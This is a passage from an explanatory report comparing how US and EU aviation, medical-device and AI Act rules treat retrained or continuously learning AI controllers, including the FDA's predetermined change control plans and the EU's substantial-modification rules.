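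The FAA considers it impossible to check each version of an AI system that keeps learning, so a manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The agency thinks this may require new regulations, for example on continuous monitoring or repeated certification. It gives work on these systems low priority and expected in 2024 that the work would remain at an early research stage for more than three years. For safety-critical AI that no longer learns once trained, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years.

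Even a fixed network fits poorly into the existing process. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for thousands of network weights. The FAA suggests that new methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, but it lists these as a research topic.

It also lists runtime assurance as a research topic, and includes the question of why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the main system. The earlier cases suggest an answer. Full braking or a level turn can keep a vehicle safe, but neither gets it to its destination.

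The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation. For now, the FAA agrees on criteria with each company separately and encourages companies to start with less critical functions. It expects the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk in experimental aircraft and small drones. Flights by research aircraft with changing software therefore provide useful experience, but they don't show how to certify such software for an airliner.

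### Europe's proposal and an unfinished standard

In November 2025, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, if it uses supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, so the current proposal doesn't cover policies trained that way, even if they never change after approval.

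EASA also publishes non-binding guidance on machine learning. The first version, from 2021, covered only models whose training had ended before approval. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the new specifications to particular areas of aviation.

Two standards organizations, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. They opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, and their slides from that month listed June 2026 as the publication target (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

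The FAA describes the document as a standard for learned AI, so it would not provide a way to certify learning in flight. It won't be certain whether the standard will contain anything specific to reinforcement learning until the final text appears.

### Approving medical updates in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve future changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer may later make the changes in the plan without a new application.

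FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, including the performance it should achieve.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance.
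3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that changes be few, specific and testable by the manufacturer. Changes that can qualify include retraining on new data from the same group of patients and the same type of signal, supporting another make of scanner, and making a version for a particular group of patients within those the device already serves. A change in the device's intended use cannot qualify.

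The plan must also state how often updates will happen and whether every device will receive the same updates. Some manufacturers may want to adapt a device to each hospital or patient, which would create many versions to check.

Updates may install automatically, which the guidance calls "continuous learning". The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what can change. A certified parameter region could be one such boundary.

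An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, before the 2022 law. This authorization shows the approach can work for a real product, but the software advises a person and doesn't control a machine.

### How the manufacturer tests a planned change

The protocol's four parts cover how the manufacturer will collect and separate data, retrain the model, evaluate the result, and release the update. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. If an update misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

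The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. Suppose a device detects 95% of dangerous events, and each update may do up to one percentage point worse than the version before it. After ten updates, the detection rate could be 85%, even though every update met the limit. If no version may be more than one point worse than the original, the rate can't fall below 94%.

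A manufacturer will usually need a new submission in any of these cases:

- The plan doesn't include the change, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- The plan includes the change, but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol.
- The manufacturer wants to change the plan itself.

The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorized plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA can respond by seizing devices or going to court.

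If the manufacturer follows the plan, the FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of those changes again, and the next application only has to summarize them. The agency therefore examines the test method in advance but may never look closely at the results for a particular update.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

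Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will remain compliant. This is the same idea as the FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what the provider must document. Technical standards could supply that detail, but they are late.

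Another provision concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose software sends repair crews to the districts where it expects power failures. The crews find more faults in those districts because they look there more often, and the software learns to send even more crews. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain. The rule is about bias, so it covers only part of the problem that a policy's actions determine what data it collects.

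### What applies now in the EU

The EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply. Its amendment, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, 2026. The dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency duties for certain AI systems | August 2, 2026 |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | December 2, 2027 |
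| Requirements for high-risk systems in products under EU safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

The EU did not postpone the Act's section on conformity assessments, which contains the rule on predetermined changes. But there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

Much of the Act also doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars or, since the amendment, industrial machinery. The EU regulates these products through separate laws for each sector. Aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including the one on feedback loops, and the European Commission must add comparable requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Neither set of requirements includes the rule on substantial modification, so the treatment of a retrained controller will depend on each sector's own law.

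The European Union's amendment also clarifies a grace period for high-risk systems. A company that has sold at least one unit of a system before the requirements begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The amendment's explanatory text does not specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a significant change. A company that finds a safety fault might therefore hesitate to retrain the network, because the update could bring the whole system under the Act.

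### One retrained controller in three places

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that reads five sensors every second and adjusts a machine. A year after deploying the network, the company retrains it on field data. The inputs, outputs and layers stay the same, but every weight changes, and average performance improves.

| Where the controller works | The company retrains it and releases a new version | It retrains itself in use |
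| --- | --- | --- |
| US civil aircraft | The company must show again that the new version is safe | No accepted method yet |
| EU civil aircraft | EASA's proposed specifications don't cover reinforcement learning | The same |
| Infusion pump in the US | No new submission if an authorized plan covers the change and the update passes its tests; otherwise probably a new submission | Possible if the plan allows automatic updates |
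| Power grid in the EU | No high-risk requirements until December 2027; after that, a new assessment if the change is a substantial modification | The same, unless the provider determined the changes in advance |

For the aircraft, the FAA would ask for evidence that the controller performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. The amount of evidence depends on how dangerous a failure would be. The evidence may include extensive stress tests of the network, followed by tests of the complete system and the aircraft.

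For the pump, the FDA would expect the statistical comparisons set out in the plan. These are straightforward for software that reads scans, since the old and new versions can process the same stored images. A controller is harder to test this way because patient records show only how patients responded to the old policy's doses, and the new policy would have given different ones. The company therefore needs a clinical study or a simulator. Evidence from a simulator depends on an environment model, just as a proof does.

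The AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for electricity supply, carry out their own conformity assessments, so the company would check its power-grid controller itself. The company would have to document the controller's accuracy and robustness and any measures against feedback loops. It would also decide, at least at first, whether an unplanned update affected compliance.

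A formal proof is optional in all three places. It could support an application, but it is not sufficient under any of these rules, and the company would still have to show that the model used in the proof matched the real machine.

### Should regulators approve changes in advance?

The best argument for advance approval is that it makes safety fixes faster. If every significant update needs its own review, a system with a known fault can stay in use while the manufacturer prepares an application and waits for a decision. The manufacturer may also save up several fixes for one submission.

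Setting the pass marks before retraining is another advantage. A company that writes its test after seeing the new model's results can choose one the model will pass. An authorized plan makes that harder and lets the regulator object to a weak test before anyone relies on it.

The main objection is that limiting the kind of change does not limit behavior. "Retrain on new data, with the same inputs and outputs" allows any weights that pass the tests. The two-weight policy in the previous section kept the same inputs and outputs but became dangerous in its original task, and only a test on that task would have revealed the danger.

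Ruling out rare failures takes so many test runs without a failure that repeating them for every update may be impractical. Unless the plan limits the number of attempts, an unsafe version could pass by luck. A mistake in the plan can also affect every update. For example, if the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs in real use, no version will be tested against that fault before release.

Approving updates in advance therefore seems reasonable where people can quickly notice a bad update and reverse it, as with software that helps staff take better images. It is much riskier for a controller that could kill someone before anyone noticed a bad update. For such systems, the plan should also require protection that doesn't depend on average performance, such as a fixed layer of limits or a proof that the new weights meet the same safety constraint as the old ones.

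The manufacturer could include such a proof among the plan's acceptance criteria. For a small network, a single-decision check would add negligible delay, but a closed-loop proof could take days or longer. Either way, the manufacturer would still need field data to check the proof's assumptions.
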